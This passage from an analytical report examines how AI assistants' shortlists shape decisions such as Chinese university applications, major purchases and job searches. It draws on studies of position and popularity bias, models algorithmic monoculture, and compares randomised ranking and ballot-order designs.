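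These fixes require a set of options to reorder. When a model writes a list from memory, there is no such set, so the closest equivalent is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each name appears.

### People and models reading the same kind of list

People may be more affected by order than many language models are. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*) tested 13 models released between 2024 and 2026. They ran each model as 1,440 separate agents, each with its own age, country and taste in music, gave each agent a list of 48 song titles in random order, and had it pick four to read. Most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B (2025) and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early positions.

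The researchers compared this with data from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, and found that people favoured early places far more than the models did, probably because a model processes the whole list, while a person gets tired or bored before the end. Wadi and Ma's shopping agents differed from people in the same way.

The comparison is rough. The people listened to songs, decided how many to try and then chose whether to download them, while the agents had to pick exactly four titles and then read the lyrics. The list was also far longer than an AI shortlist. The result doesn't show that a person would be more biased than a model when comparing two similar résumés.

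Although the language-model agents showed less position bias, they concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did with their downloads, even before seeing what others had picked. When Hashemi and colleagues showed them how many earlier agents had recommended each song, the agents moved much further from their independent choices than people had. With the songs still in random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as in the human data.

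Popularity may influence a model more than position does. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o kept choosing headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers until they cost about 13 per cent more than an otherwise identical pair. Being listed first offset a price difference of 3.2 per cent at most.

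## How people use AI lists when choosing universities and major purchases

Audits record what AI systems list, but not how people use the lists. China's university applications are a good place to study this, because millions of families face the same kind of choice in the same few weeks each summer.

### Applying to university in China

Most Chinese students can reach university only through the gaokao, a national exam for which 12.9 million people registered in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). They get their scores in late June and then have about a week to submit a ranked list of courses. The newsletter datayuan, in *千问总裁吴嘉:为每个考生提供一位免费专业的AI志愿填报专家*, quotes Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's AI assistant Qwen, as saying that families must choose from more than 3,000 institutions and 2,000 subjects.

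Chinese provinces used to let students list six to ten choices. Many now allow several dozen, and some allow as many as 112, according to *From Scores to Careers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A government system starts with the highest-scoring student and gives each student the first course on their list that still has a place. It sends a student's file to only one university in each round (陈, 2026, *2026高考咨询Q&A丨考生最关心的100个问题集锦·榜首问答篇(下)*). A student who lists a safe course above a preferred one will therefore get the safe one.

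In June 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu launched free tools to help with these lists. The companies were competing for users of their AI assistants, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen provides a calendar of deadlines, answers questions and writes a personal report once the student has a score. Tencent added its tool to its Yuanbao assistant and QQ Browser, and Baidu added application reports to its search engine.

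The education ministry runs a free system, which 郑 (2026) describes in *"阳光志愿"信息服务系统改版升级*. A student enters a score or provincial rank, and the system uses past admission scores to pick out universities and courses. It covers ordinary admissions in 31 provinces and regions and has an AI assistant that answers questions. Students can also filter by interests and career plans, and universities supply the data directly, according to 北京日报's *高考志愿填报官方免费工具升级！AI助手24小时随问随答* (2026). The results are for reference only, and students submit their choices on a separate provincial site.

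Some of these tools produce far more than a shortlist. Chen and colleagues show an example from August 2024 in which Quark, another Alibaba app, listed 509 universities for a student in Henan province with a score of 600. It estimated the chance of admission to each, classing 16 as ambitious, 46 as realistic and 447 as safe. Hardly any family will study 509 entries, so the order and the filters strongly affect which universities they consider.

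### How many people use them

In *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, Zhang (2026) reports that the market research firm iiMedia Research found 78.4 per cent of candidates had used AI to look for universities or draft an application plan. More than 60 per cent of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. The firm expected the tools to have over 92 million users in 2026, about seven for every candidate.

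Alibaba's own count is also much larger than the number of candidates. By 8 July, more than 40 million users had asked Qwen about applications, and Qwen had issued 23 million free reports, according to 网易智能's *AI填志愿成新趋势* (2026). Many of the users are presumably parents and younger students, and one family can request several reports. None of these figures measures how many students applied for a course because a tool suggested it. One student told Xinhua that she would use AI to gather information but would trust her teachers and parents if they disagreed with the AI.

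About half of the more than 5,000 US high school students in one survey used AI to help them choose a college, Prothero (2026) reports in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* Students also said AI influenced where they applied, though they may not be good judges of that. In a survey by the consulting firm EAB, about a third of parents helping with the college search used AI for it, according to Walsh (2026) in *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents*.

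### Are students applying for the same courses?

In June 2026 Chinese education experts warned that relying too much on AI could contribute to a surge in similar applications, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026). This is plausible because students with the same score in the same province may get nearly the same suggestions from the same tool. In the Quark example, about 800 students had scored exactly 600.

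AI tools can disagree about which universities to recommend. For *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？* (李, 周 and 赵, 2025), Xinhua reporters posed as a 2025 candidate and asked several tools for recommendations. Only two of the nine universities matched. The test used one imaginary candidate, and errors may explain some of the disagreement. One parent told the reporters that a score of 590 had ranked about 10,000th the year before, but AI had put it between 5,000th and 6,000th.

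Admissions figures show students crowding into artificial intelligence degrees. 张 (2026), in *人工智能专业分数“杀疯了” 有学校位次提升近万名*, compared cut-offs for these degrees in Zhejiang province in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the provincial rank a student needed at five local universities. A smaller number means tougher competition.

| University | Places, 2025 and 2026 | Cut-off rank in 2025 | Cut-off rank in 2026 |
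|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 116, 120 | 22,178 | 20,656 |
| Hangzhou City University | 14, 14 | 67,409 | 60,784 |
| Wenzhou University | 53, 53 | 69,095 | 60,907 |
| Zhejiang University of Water Resources and Electric Power | 41, 52 | 106,907 | 98,394 |
| Zhejiang Shuren University | 100, 99 | 172,332 | 162,430 |

Zhejiang students also faced more competition at all four universities elsewhere in China that 张 examined. The cut-off rank for the nine courses tightened by 6 to 14 per cent, although five of them had added places. A change in the number of candidates could explain part of this, since the comparison does not include other subjects.

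A forecast based on the 2025 cut-offs would have misled some applicants. A student ranked 65,000th would have got into Wenzhou's course in 2025 with about 4,000 ranks to spare, but would have missed it by about 4,000 in 2026. Because applicants list several dozen choices, that student would normally get a place on a course lower on their list. Congestion in this system therefore mostly changes who gets which course, and is less likely to leave places empty than in the example where each nurse applies to only one hospital.

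The figures don't show that AI advice caused the rise. In *2026年高考投档线释放哪些信号*, 吴 and 杨 (2026) found that cut-offs also rose for several microchip and electrical engineering courses. They link the trend to job prospects and government priorities, including the national grid company's plan to invest 4 trillion yuan over five years. An education expert they interviewed compared the rush into AI with an earlier rush into computing, which began long before AI advice tools existed.

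The tools may still have added to the rush. Alibaba noticed that users often asked which new subjects were growing, so it added a section on trends in the AI era to its 2026 reports. The audits also found that language models tend to favour AI-related courses. Researchers could look for this influence by comparing AI degrees that the tools often recommended with similar ones they seldom recommended. They would need students' application forms as well as admissions figures, because a course with 53 places admits about 53 students however many people want it.

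### Families who can't pay for advice

Without an AI tool, many families would get very little advice. Wu Jia said that fewer than 5 per cent of families hire a professional planner and that comparable services often cost more than 5,000 yuan, or about 700 US dollars. Alibaba benefits from that comparison, but the experts in Chen and colleagues' study gave a similar price.

*How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reports an interview with a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant. His family had known only about universities near home. Chatbots showed him universities across the country that his son could get into with his score, and the son now hopes to study in Shenzhen. The driver thought a human consultant would have been better, but the AI lists gave his family more universities to choose from.

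Paid advice is not necessarily better. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that some consultants were using fake credentials and AI-generated advice to sell services costing thousands of yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* (2026).

### How families used Quark

Chen and colleagues interviewed 32 people about Quark and similar tools. Twenty-four were students or family members, and eight were experts, including teachers, counsellors and admissions staff.

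Parents usually led the search. Nine participants said students had little involvement and mainly crossed options off a list that parents or experts had drawn up. One parent said their child didn't want to study psychology or work with machines or people, but couldn't say which branch of engineering appealed. Students can avoid a bad course this way, but they won't find a good one that is missing from the list.

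Few families accepted Quark's suggestions unchanged. Some spent the last three months of school narrowing about 200 suggested universities to about 20. Sixteen participants said they or their parents had watched live-streamed advice, and six had used guidebooks. Six said their parents had consulted an agency.

This work was much easier for some families than for others. One father with a doctorate prepared plans for several possible scores months before the results and paid for a second tool to check the first. Another parent, who had left education after middle school and worked more than ten hours a day, found written information hard to follow and spent two years taking notes on live streams. A free list gives both families the same starting point, but the first family is better able to spot its mistakes.

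The order in which Quark presented information may also have influenced families. Everyone kept the default setting, which put universities before subjects, although 21 of the 32 participants considered long-term career prospects crucial. When families browsed subjects, Quark ranked them by how often people searched for them and marked popular ones with a flame. Experts thought this steered families towards subjects such as computer science. Such a ranking can also reinforce itself, because placing a subject near the top can lead more people to search for it.

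The participants came mostly from northern China and were recalling decisions they had already made, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It also predates the 2026 tools, and families may cut and compare fewer options when a tool gives them what looks like a finished plan.

### Recorded sessions with Google's AI Mode

To avoid relying on memory, a study of American shoppers recorded their screens while they used Google's AI Mode, a version of search that writes an answer to the user's question. Citation Labs' *The Funnel’s New Gatekeeper* and Indig's *How consumers navigate high-stakes purchases in AI Mode* (2026) both describe the study.

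Citation Labs, a search-marketing firm, ran the study with Clickstream Solutions, which does research on search, and Indig, who writes a newsletter for search marketers. Citation Labs sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about being left off AI lists.

The 48 participants completed 185 tasks, 149 with AI Mode and 36 with ordinary Google search. In each task, they thought aloud while choosing two or three finalists among televisions, laptops, washer and dryer sets or car insurers. They mostly chose for a hypothetical friend or a business, and they bought nothing.

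According to the detailed counts, people took their finalists straight from the AI's answer in 117 of the 147 AI Mode tasks that analysts could classify, or 80 per cent. The accounts give two other figures, 74 and 88 per cent.

| Where the finalists came from | AI Mode tasks | Average sources consulted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer, with no outside check | 117 | 1.5 | 171 seconds |
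| The AI's answer, after an outside check | 15 | 2.7 | 215 seconds |
| A mixture of the AI's answer and the participant's own finds | 7 | 2.9 | 224 seconds |
| The participant's own search | 8 | 3.4 | 260 seconds |

Participants' first choice was the item ranked first in the AI's answer in 74 per cent of the 137 tasks where analysts could determine its rank. It was ranked third or lower in 10 per cent. The analysts counted rank within each section of the answer, and a section typically had two to five items.

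Most people did little checking. They clicked nothing in 64 per cent of AI Mode tasks, ranging from 47 per cent for washers and dryers to 85 per cent for insurance. They visited another website in 23 per cent of tasks, usually to confirm a detail about something they were already considering. In 17 of the 117 tasks with no outside check, they checked something within AI Mode, such as opening a product card to see a price.

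People who passed over the first item usually did so because they recognised another brand, but 81 per cent of them still chose their finalists from the AI's answer. Participants knew less about insurance than televisions, and the AI's wording was a main reason for their choice in 59 per cent of insurance tasks, compared with 24 per cent of television tasks. A school leaver choosing a first degree is probably more like the insurance shoppers, because they have little experience to help them judge the AI's description.

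Relying on the AI's wording led to some careless judgements. Analysts assessed how well people understood prices in 16 insurance tasks. In 10 of them, people accepted general estimates without checking whether they applied to the friend's state, age or driving record. Some then ruled out insurers because of those estimates.

Participants complained about a narrow choice in 15 per cent of AI Mode tasks and 11 per cent of search tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Eric Van Buskirk of Clickstream Solutions concluded from this that people were satisfied. They may have been, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of what the list left out.

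### What people would have chosen without the list

Taking an option from a list does not mean that the list changed the choice. The nurse might pick the first hospital on her list because it is first, because it is the best of the five, or because she already wanted to work there. The AI Mode researchers did not shuffle the answers, so their figure of 74 per cent combines all three reasons and does not isolate the effect of position.

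The effect of the whole list on one option is also a difference between two shares:

effect of the list = share choosing the option with the list − share who would have chosen it without the list

The insurer Geico was a finalist in 52 per cent of the AI Mode insurance tasks. If 45 per cent of participants would have named it anyway because they knew its advertisements, the list added only 7 percentage points. If only 20 per cent would have, the list added 32. Recordings of people using AI Mode don't show how many would have named Geico without the list.

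The ordinary searches are a poor substitute for a comparison group. Participants seemed to look further in these tasks than in AI Mode, building their own list in 56 per cent and visiting another website in 67 per cent. But there were only 36 tasks, all about laptops or insurance, and participants did them after two tasks in AI Mode. Google's AI summaries also appeared in many of the results. In the nine search tasks where participants actively used a summary, they mostly took their finalists from it, much as they did in AI Mode.

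The randomised car-comparison experiment described earlier is better evidence that AI reduces searching. However, its participants were answering set questions, so it doesn't show how people form a shortlist to suit their own needs.

Chiang and colleagues' high-school trial in New York did have a comparison group. Its results suggest that about two thirds of the students who applied to a programme on their list would have applied to one anyway.

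Researchers could run a similar trial in China by inviting a random group of students to use the ministry's tool and comparing their application forms with those of students who weren't invited. Comparing users with non-users would be much less reliable, because if nearly four in five candidates already use AI, the rest may differ in other ways, such as having a teacher they trust or already knowing which course they want.

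## Estimating how far an AI shortlist narrows a life decision

Any estimate of how far an AI shortlist narrows a decision has to start from how many options people compare without AI. A list of five can help someone who would have compared only two, but may leave someone who would have compared twelve worse off. Surveys measure this baseline well for mortgages and less directly for homes and universities.

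### How many options people consider without AI

Two US agencies, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, survey people who have recently taken out a home loan. They draw a random sample of about 6,000 new loans each quarter (Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues, 2026, *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Technical Documentation*). They ask borrowers how many lenders or brokers they seriously considered, which is very close to asking for the size of their consideration set.

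Among people who borrowed to buy a home in 2023, 42 per cent considered one lender or broker, 39 per cent two, 15 per cent three and 4 per cent more than three (Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues, 2025, *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Public Use File Select Weighted Tabulations*). They considered about 1.8 on average, and 66 per cent applied to just one.

These figures may understate how much choice borrowers had, because 44 per cent of them applied through a broker who works with several lenders. But the figures have changed little in ten years. In 2013, long before AI assistants, 46 per cent of borrowers considered only one lender. Borrowers used websites more over the decade but still compared very few lenders.

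People take longer to choose the home itself. The National Association of Realtors' *2026 Home Buyers and Sellers Generational Trends* (2026) reports that buyers typically searched for 10 weeks and that 56 per cent said finding the right property was the hardest step. This suggests they compared many homes, though search time is only an indirect measure. Yet 74 per cent interviewed only one estate agent, almost the same share as in the association's *2025 Home Buyers and Sellers Generational Trends* (2025).

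Of these decisions, choosing an agent is probably the closest to choosing a doctor, because in both cases people pick a professional whose work is hard to judge in advance. Forty-three per cent of buyers found their agent through a friend, neighbour or relative. A baseline of one or two doctors is therefore a reasonable guess. The baseline of a handful of employers for someone changing jobs is also a guess.

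University applicants consider more options. In 2025–26, about 1.5 million people applied to 1,146 institutions through the Common App, a shared application form. They sent an average of 7.06 applications each, up from 6.79 a year earlier (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, 2026). Students presumably decide against applying to some of the universities they look at, so they probably consider more than seven.

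A list of five would therefore widen the choice for about 98 per cent of the mortgage borrowers, if they read all of it. It would narrow the choice for a typical Common App applicant who used only that list.

### One person's choice and everyone's choices

A list can give each person more options and still concentrate the choices of the whole population. Among mortgage borrowers who bought a home in 2023, 53 per cent said an existing relationship with a bank was important in choosing their lender, 52 per cent said a recommendation from a friend, relative or colleague was, and 44 per cent said a nearby branch was. People have different banks, friends and neighbourhoods, so a thousand borrowers who each consider two lenders might consider a hundred different lenders in total.

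Now suppose an assistant gives all thousand borrowers the same five names and they consider no other lenders. Each person considers five lenders instead of two, but the group as a whole considers five instead of a hundred. A survey of how many lenders each borrower considered would show an improvement, even though the other 95 lenders would lose all their customers from this group.

This is why the number of options each person considers has to be estimated separately from the effective number of options for a population. The surveys above measure only the number each person considers.

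### One list for everyone

Suppose 100 hospitals would suit a group of nurses equally well. Without an assistant, the nurses spread themselves evenly across the hospitals, so the effective number of options is 100. Now suppose an assistant gives every nurse the same list of five hospitals. Of the nurses, 40 per cent choose the first hospital, and 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent choose the second to fifth, respectively.

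The selection step cuts the effective number of options from 100 to 5, a factor of 20, and the ordering step cuts it from 5 to about 3.8, a factor of about 1.3.

Not everyone will follow the list. If a share u of the nurses does and the rest choose as before, each hospital's overall share is

share = u × (share among those who follow the list) + (1 − u) × (share among the rest)

When half the nurses follow the shortlist, the top hospital gets 20.5 per cent of all nurses (half of 40 per cent plus half of 1 per cent). The other four on the list get 13, 8, 6.5 and 4.5 per cent, and each of the 95 unlisted hospitals gets 0.5 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.074, so the effective number of hospitals is about 13.5.

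When half the nurses follow the list, the effective number of hospitals falls by much more than half, to 13.5, because squaring the shares gives the largest ones most of the weight. It is about 80 when a tenth of the nurses follow the list, 38 when a quarter do and 5.8 when four fifths do. The figure of 13.5 overstates the loss for an unlisted hospital, which still gets half as many nurses as it did before.

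### Uneven baselines and lists that differ

Even without AI, people don't spread evenly across their options. Suppose ten well-known hospitals attract half the nurses in equal shares, and ninety others split the rest equally. The effective number of hospitals is then 36 before anyone uses an assistant. If half the nurses follow a common list of five well-known hospitals, that number falls to about 10. If the list names five lesser-known hospitals instead, it falls to about 13. A list of well-known hospitals is more likely, since the brands that models recommended most prominently tended to be the ones people searched for.

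A more lopsided baseline can reverse the result. Suppose two large hospitals attract 80 per cent of the nurses and the other 98 share the rest, which gives an effective number of 3.1. If half the nurses follow a list of five lesser-known hospitals, the number rises to 6.8. Even a list with the two large hospitals at the top raises it to 3.6, because some nurses go to the other three hospitals on the list. The family in Guangzhou who had known only about nearby universities may have been in a similar position.

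The calculation also changes if the assistant gives people different lists. In the even case, if it draws five hospitals at random from all 100 for each nurse, the effective number for the group stays at 100, even though each nurse sees only five. If it draws the five from the same 20 hospitals each time, the effective number is 20 when every nurse follows the lists and 50 when half do.

Variation at the bottom of the list has little effect on how concentrated choices are. Suppose everyone follows a list whose top three names never change, while the last two vary among the other 97 hospitals. The effective number rises only from 3.8 to 4.1, because 80 per cent of people choose one of the top three. If the last two names stay fixed and the top three vary instead, it rises to about 37. An audit that only counts how many different names an assistant produces could therefore show plenty of variety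 even when most people choose the same few hospitals.

### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below all start from the uneven baseline of 36, with half the nurses going to ten well-known hospitals. They assume that the common list names five of those ten. Multiplying the first three inputs in the table gives the share of all nurses whom the common list steers. In the middle case, that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one nurse in eight. The cases also assume that everyone else, including nurses who follow some other list, spreads out as before.

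The last column shows how far the middle result moves when a single input goes from its low value to its high one.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Effective number when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI for the decision | 33% | 50% | 78% | 30.5 to 22.8 |
| Users whose choice follows the list | 6% | 50% | 80% | 35.1 to 22.5 |
| Followers who get the same list | 20% | 50% | 100% | 32.8 to 19.6 |
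| Shares by place, from the top down | 20% each | 40, 25, 15, 12, 8% | 74, 16, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3% | 28.3 to 24.3 |
| **Effective number (36 without AI)** | **35.8** | **27.5** | **4.0** | |

In the low case, the population's choices stay almost as varied as before. The effective number of options falls by about a quarter in the middle case and by nearly nine tenths in the high case. The evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

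The low value for the use of AI comes from the survey of American parents helping with a college search, the middle value from the survey of American students, and the high value from the survey of Chinese university candidates, all described earlier. The middle value may also suit home buyers, since El Issa's *2026 Home Buyer Report* found that 48 per cent of prospective buyers in the United States plan to use AI. But using AI for part of a decision is very different from choosing an option from its list.

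There is much less evidence on how many users follow a list. The low value is the effect of the personalised lists in the New York school trial, where students had many other sources. The high value comes from the AI Mode recordings and is best treated as an upper bound, because the recordings had no comparison group. The middle value is an assumption.

Only the high value for the share of followers who get the same list has any measurement to support it. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* reports identical sets of drill brands, with the models consistently ranking DeWalt highest. Nurses looking for work differ in where they live and what they want, so their lists should overlap less. How much less is unknown, so the values of 20 and 50 per cent are assumptions.

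The low and middle cases use assumed shares for each place. The high case uses the first choices recorded in AI Mode, which reflect quality as well as position, and divides the share for third place or lower equally among the last three places. The baseline of 36 is also an assumption. Unlike the other inputs, it helps determine whether a list concentrates choices or spreads them out.

The overlap between people's lists affects the result most of the four inputs in the table, followed closely by the share of users who follow the list. A different choice of ranges could reverse that order. Researchers could measure overlap fairly easily by collecting a few hundred real requests from people with similar needs, sending them to the main assistants, and counting how often each name appears in each position on the list.

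Order has the smallest effect in the middle case. Even if everyone who followed a list took the first name on it, the effective number would fall only to about 21. Order matters more when most people follow the same list. In the high case, the effective number would be 7.6 instead of 4.0 with the milder shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent.

Each case also describes a single moment, but concentration can grow over time if a system learns from people's earlier choices. Hashemi and colleagues tested this with AI agents recommending songs. In 12 of 13 models, the agents moved further from their independent judgement when songs were listed by popularity than when they appeared in random order with the number of earlier recommendations beside them. The first 30 agents' choices then predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did. People showed the same pattern when songs were listed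 by popularity. An assistant that ranked hospitals by how many nurses had picked them could move from the middle case towards the high one, though nobody knows how strong this feedback would be for jobs.

### Do high stakes make people search further?

The mortgage survey suggests that the high case is plausible even for a life decision, when people have more to lose and so should search harder. A home loan is one of the largest commitments most people make, yet 81 per cent of those who borrowed to buy a home in 2023 seriously considered only one or two lenders, and 74 per cent picked the lender before the type of loan. Although 96 per cent said a lower interest rate was important in choosing their mortgage, only 40 per cent checked other sources to see whether the terms were reasonable.

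Home buyers spent ten weeks looking for a house, but most hired the first agent they interviewed, which shows that the same person can search hard for one thing and barely at all for another. The reason may be that houses are easier to compare than agents. Buyers can learn a good deal about a house from photographs, but they can't easily judge a stranger's skill as an agent, so they rely on a recommendation. An AI shortlist is also a recommendation, and people will probably rely on it most when the options are hardest to judge for themselves.

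University applicants fit the argument better. The average number of Common App applications per student has risen 49 per cent since 2016–17. But a shared form also makes each extra application easier to send, so the rise could be due as much to lower effort as to higher stakes.

The hiring evidence partly supports the argument. On the freelancing site Lu studied, a "recommended" badge had nearly five times as much effect on hiring for low-value jobs as for high-value ones. If high stakes weakened the effect of list order by the same factor, the shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent would move four fifths of the way towards an equal split, to 24, 21, 19, 18.4 and 17.6 per cent. The effective number would then rise from 3.8 to 4.9 if everyone followed the same list.

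Careful reading can achieve little more than that, because a nurse who studies all five entries still sees only five. High stakes make a much bigger difference if they lead people to look beyond the list. In the example with 100 equally suitable hospitals, the effective number rises from 3.8 to 13.5 if half the nurses search on their own. In the middle case, halving the share of users who follow the list raises the effective number from 27.5 to about 32.

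Lu's result doesn't show which of these responses is more common, because the employers in that study could see every applicant. Their stakes affected how they treated a full list rather than a shortlist. The mortgage figures suggest that many people facing a large decision consider few options on their own, but those people had no AI list to react to.

### When many people rely on the same algorithm

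When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Most of the research is about employers and lenders screening applicants, but nurses create a similar pattern when they all ask the same assistant to suggest hospitals to work at.

A shared algorithm may repeat its mistakes everywhere it is used. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that decisions can also be worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement.

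For example, suppose three nurses, two good and one unsuitable, apply to two hospitals with one post each. Both hospitals use the same algorithm, which ranks the unsuitable nurse first 5 per cent of the time and second 25 per cent. The hospitals hire in turn, each taking the highest-ranked nurse still available, so one of them hires the unsuitable nurse 30 per cent of the time.

Now let each hospital make its own, less accurate ranking, which puts the unsuitable nurse first 7 per cent of the time and second 30 per cent of the time. The first hospital hires that nurse 7 per cent of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the good nurses, and the second hospital has to choose between the other good nurse and the unsuitable one. It gets this wrong 22 per cent of the time, which is the 7 per cent plus half of the 30:

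P(unsuitable nurse hired) = 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.22 ≈ 0.27

The two hospitals make fewer bad hires between them when each ranks the nurses itself than when they share the algorithm's ranking, 27 per cent against 30, although each is a worse judge than the algorithm. When the shared ranking wrongly puts the unsuitable nurse second, the second hospital always makes the bad hire, whereas a hospital with its own ranking judges the two remaining nurses again and can avoid the mistake. The advantage would disappear if the hospitals' own judgement were much worse than the algorithm's.

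Using different products does not guarantee independent judgements. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Suggestions from competing companies' assistants may therefore overlap a good deal if the assistants learned from much the same text, as the identical lists of drills suggest.

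*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such a system as a severe bottleneck because one algorithm's decision can close many paths to the same person. It also explains that monoculture arises unplanned because few organisations have the resources to build their own systems.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result. Their main argument is that, with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. The runner-up at one employer may be the top remaining candidate at the next, so one rejection does not imply rejection everywhere.

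They illustrate this with three candidates and two employers. If rankings are random, any given candidate has a one-third chance of ending up without a job whether the employers share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible orders) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings).

The argument also applies to groups. A shared algorithm that ranks everyone from one group last will exclude that group, whereas separate algorithms might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude the whole group, though separate ones still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking determines the outcome.

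Hedden and Raghavan assume in their arithmetic that the jobs get filled, but they note that a shared algorithm could cause congestion, in which searches fail because employers pursue the same candidates. Shortlists for job seekers could also cause congestion by sending applicants to the same employers, as in the earlier example of a hundred nurses who all applied to the same five hospitals. The fixed-jobs argument is therefore most convincing where a central system fills the places, as in Chinese university admissions, and weaker where people must find openings themselves and can try only a few.

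Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more persuasive. Different algorithms can correct each other's errors, as a varied group of people can, and relying on a single algorithm loses that benefit. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over those for which its predictions are less certain. Combining many algorithms into a single ranking could remedy this and perform at least as well as using them separately, but it is unclear whether competing companies could do so in practice.

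The nurses' loss of information could last beyond a single round of applications. If no one follows a recommendation to the sixth hospital, no one writes about working there, and the next assistant has little information on which to base a suggestion.

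## Randomising which options appear and in what order

Slightly randomising the lists would send the sixth hospital some applicants, giving the next assistant something to learn from. An assistant can randomise the order of the names, which names appear, or both. Randomising which names appear usually has the larger effect.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, the assistant picks the same five hospitals as before but lists them in a new random order for each nurse. If the hospitals are equally attractive and the five places draw 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of choices, each hospital appears equally often in each place and ends up with 20 per cent. The effective number of options rises from 3.8 to 5, but it can't go higher because the list still leaves out the sixth hospital.

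A more cautious design shuffles only the options that the system cannot reliably tell apart. Suppose two of five hospitals score clearly higher than the other three, but the differences within each group are too small to rank reliably. The system then shuffles the top two and lists the other three below them, also in random order.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) describes a way to randomise the order without fixed groups. It gives each option a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. For every new list, it draws one score at random from each range and sorts the options by those scores. How often an option comes first therefore matches its estimated chance of being the best. The more two options' ranges overlap, the more often they swap places.

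Chance can also decide which options get onto the list. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, describe a weighted lottery that fills one place at a time:

chance of filling the next place = option's score / sum of the scores of all options not yet drawn

Three hospitals with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have a 45, 30 and 25 per cent chance, respectively, of being listed first. If the hospital scoring 0.9 is listed first, the other two have a 55 and 45 per cent chance of being listed second.

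In the remaining design, the system fills four places by score and gives the fifth to an option picked at random from the other suitable ones.

The table compares the designs for 20 suitable hospitals. It assumes that every nurse follows her list and that each place on the list draws the same share as before, whichever hospital fills it.

| Design | Effective number of options |
|---|---|
| Same five hospitals, same order | 3.8 |
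| Same five, with a coin toss for the top two and a shuffle of the other three | 4.0 |
| Same five, all shuffled | 5.0 |
| Four fixed hospitals and a random one in fifth place | 3.8 |
| Four fixed hospitals and a random one, all shuffled | 6.2 |
| Five drawn from 20, when ten score twice as high as the other ten | 18.2 |
| Five drawn from 20 with equal scores | 20.0 |

Reserving a slot at the bottom does almost nothing to spread choices, because fifth place draws only 8 per cent of them and sixteen hospitals share that 8 per cent. The weighted lottery spreads choices nearly as widely as an equal draw while still favouring the better hospitals.

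None of these designs makes a nurse consider more options from a single list. She still sees five hospitals and still leans towards the first, which is now chosen at random. As with any list that varies, she can see more hospitals by asking again. If each list draws five hospitals from 20 with equal chances, a given hospital has a 25 per cent chance of appearing on one list and a 58 per cent chance of appearing on at least one of three.

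Random draws also reduce congestion. In the earlier example, a hundred nurses all applied to the same five hospitals, which left 75 of the 100 posts empty. If each nurse instead applies to the top name on her own randomly drawn list, about 17 posts stay empty on average, because one hospital might by chance get eight applicants and another only three. Caps like those in the New York school trial could reduce that number further.

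A chatbot that answers from memory would first have to list possible names and check each one against the nurse's requirements. Ordinary software should then pick from that list at random, because a language model tends to produce the most likely names.

### Ballots

Some elections have long listed candidates in random order. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, US states most commonly order candidates by lottery or by party. California has used a lottery for statewide offices since 1975, as Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Before each election, the state draws all the letters of the alphabet at random and sorts the candidates' names by the new alphabet.

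Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used records of 29,076 local elections in California to show that being listed first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The effect was largest for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and too small to detect for mayor, presumably because voters know more about candidates for mayor.

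California's lottery stops people with surnames early in the alphabet from benefiting at every election, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being listed first. In most local contests, the candidate it puts first has that advantage on every ballot. Rotation lists the candidates in a different order in different areas, so that the advantage largely cancels out within one election. California does this for statewide offices, where the name at the top in one legislative district moves to the bottom in the next. Center for Civic Design (2025) cites a 1998 study of rotated ballots in New York City, in which being listed first gained a candidate more votes than the winner's margin, so a fixed order could have decided the result.

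An assistant that shuffles its list for every nurse works like rotation, because each hospital gets many turns at the top. A hospital that draws lots once to choose ten nurses for interview works more like the single draw in a local election. Every nurse has the same chance of being chosen, but those who aren't drawn get no interview.

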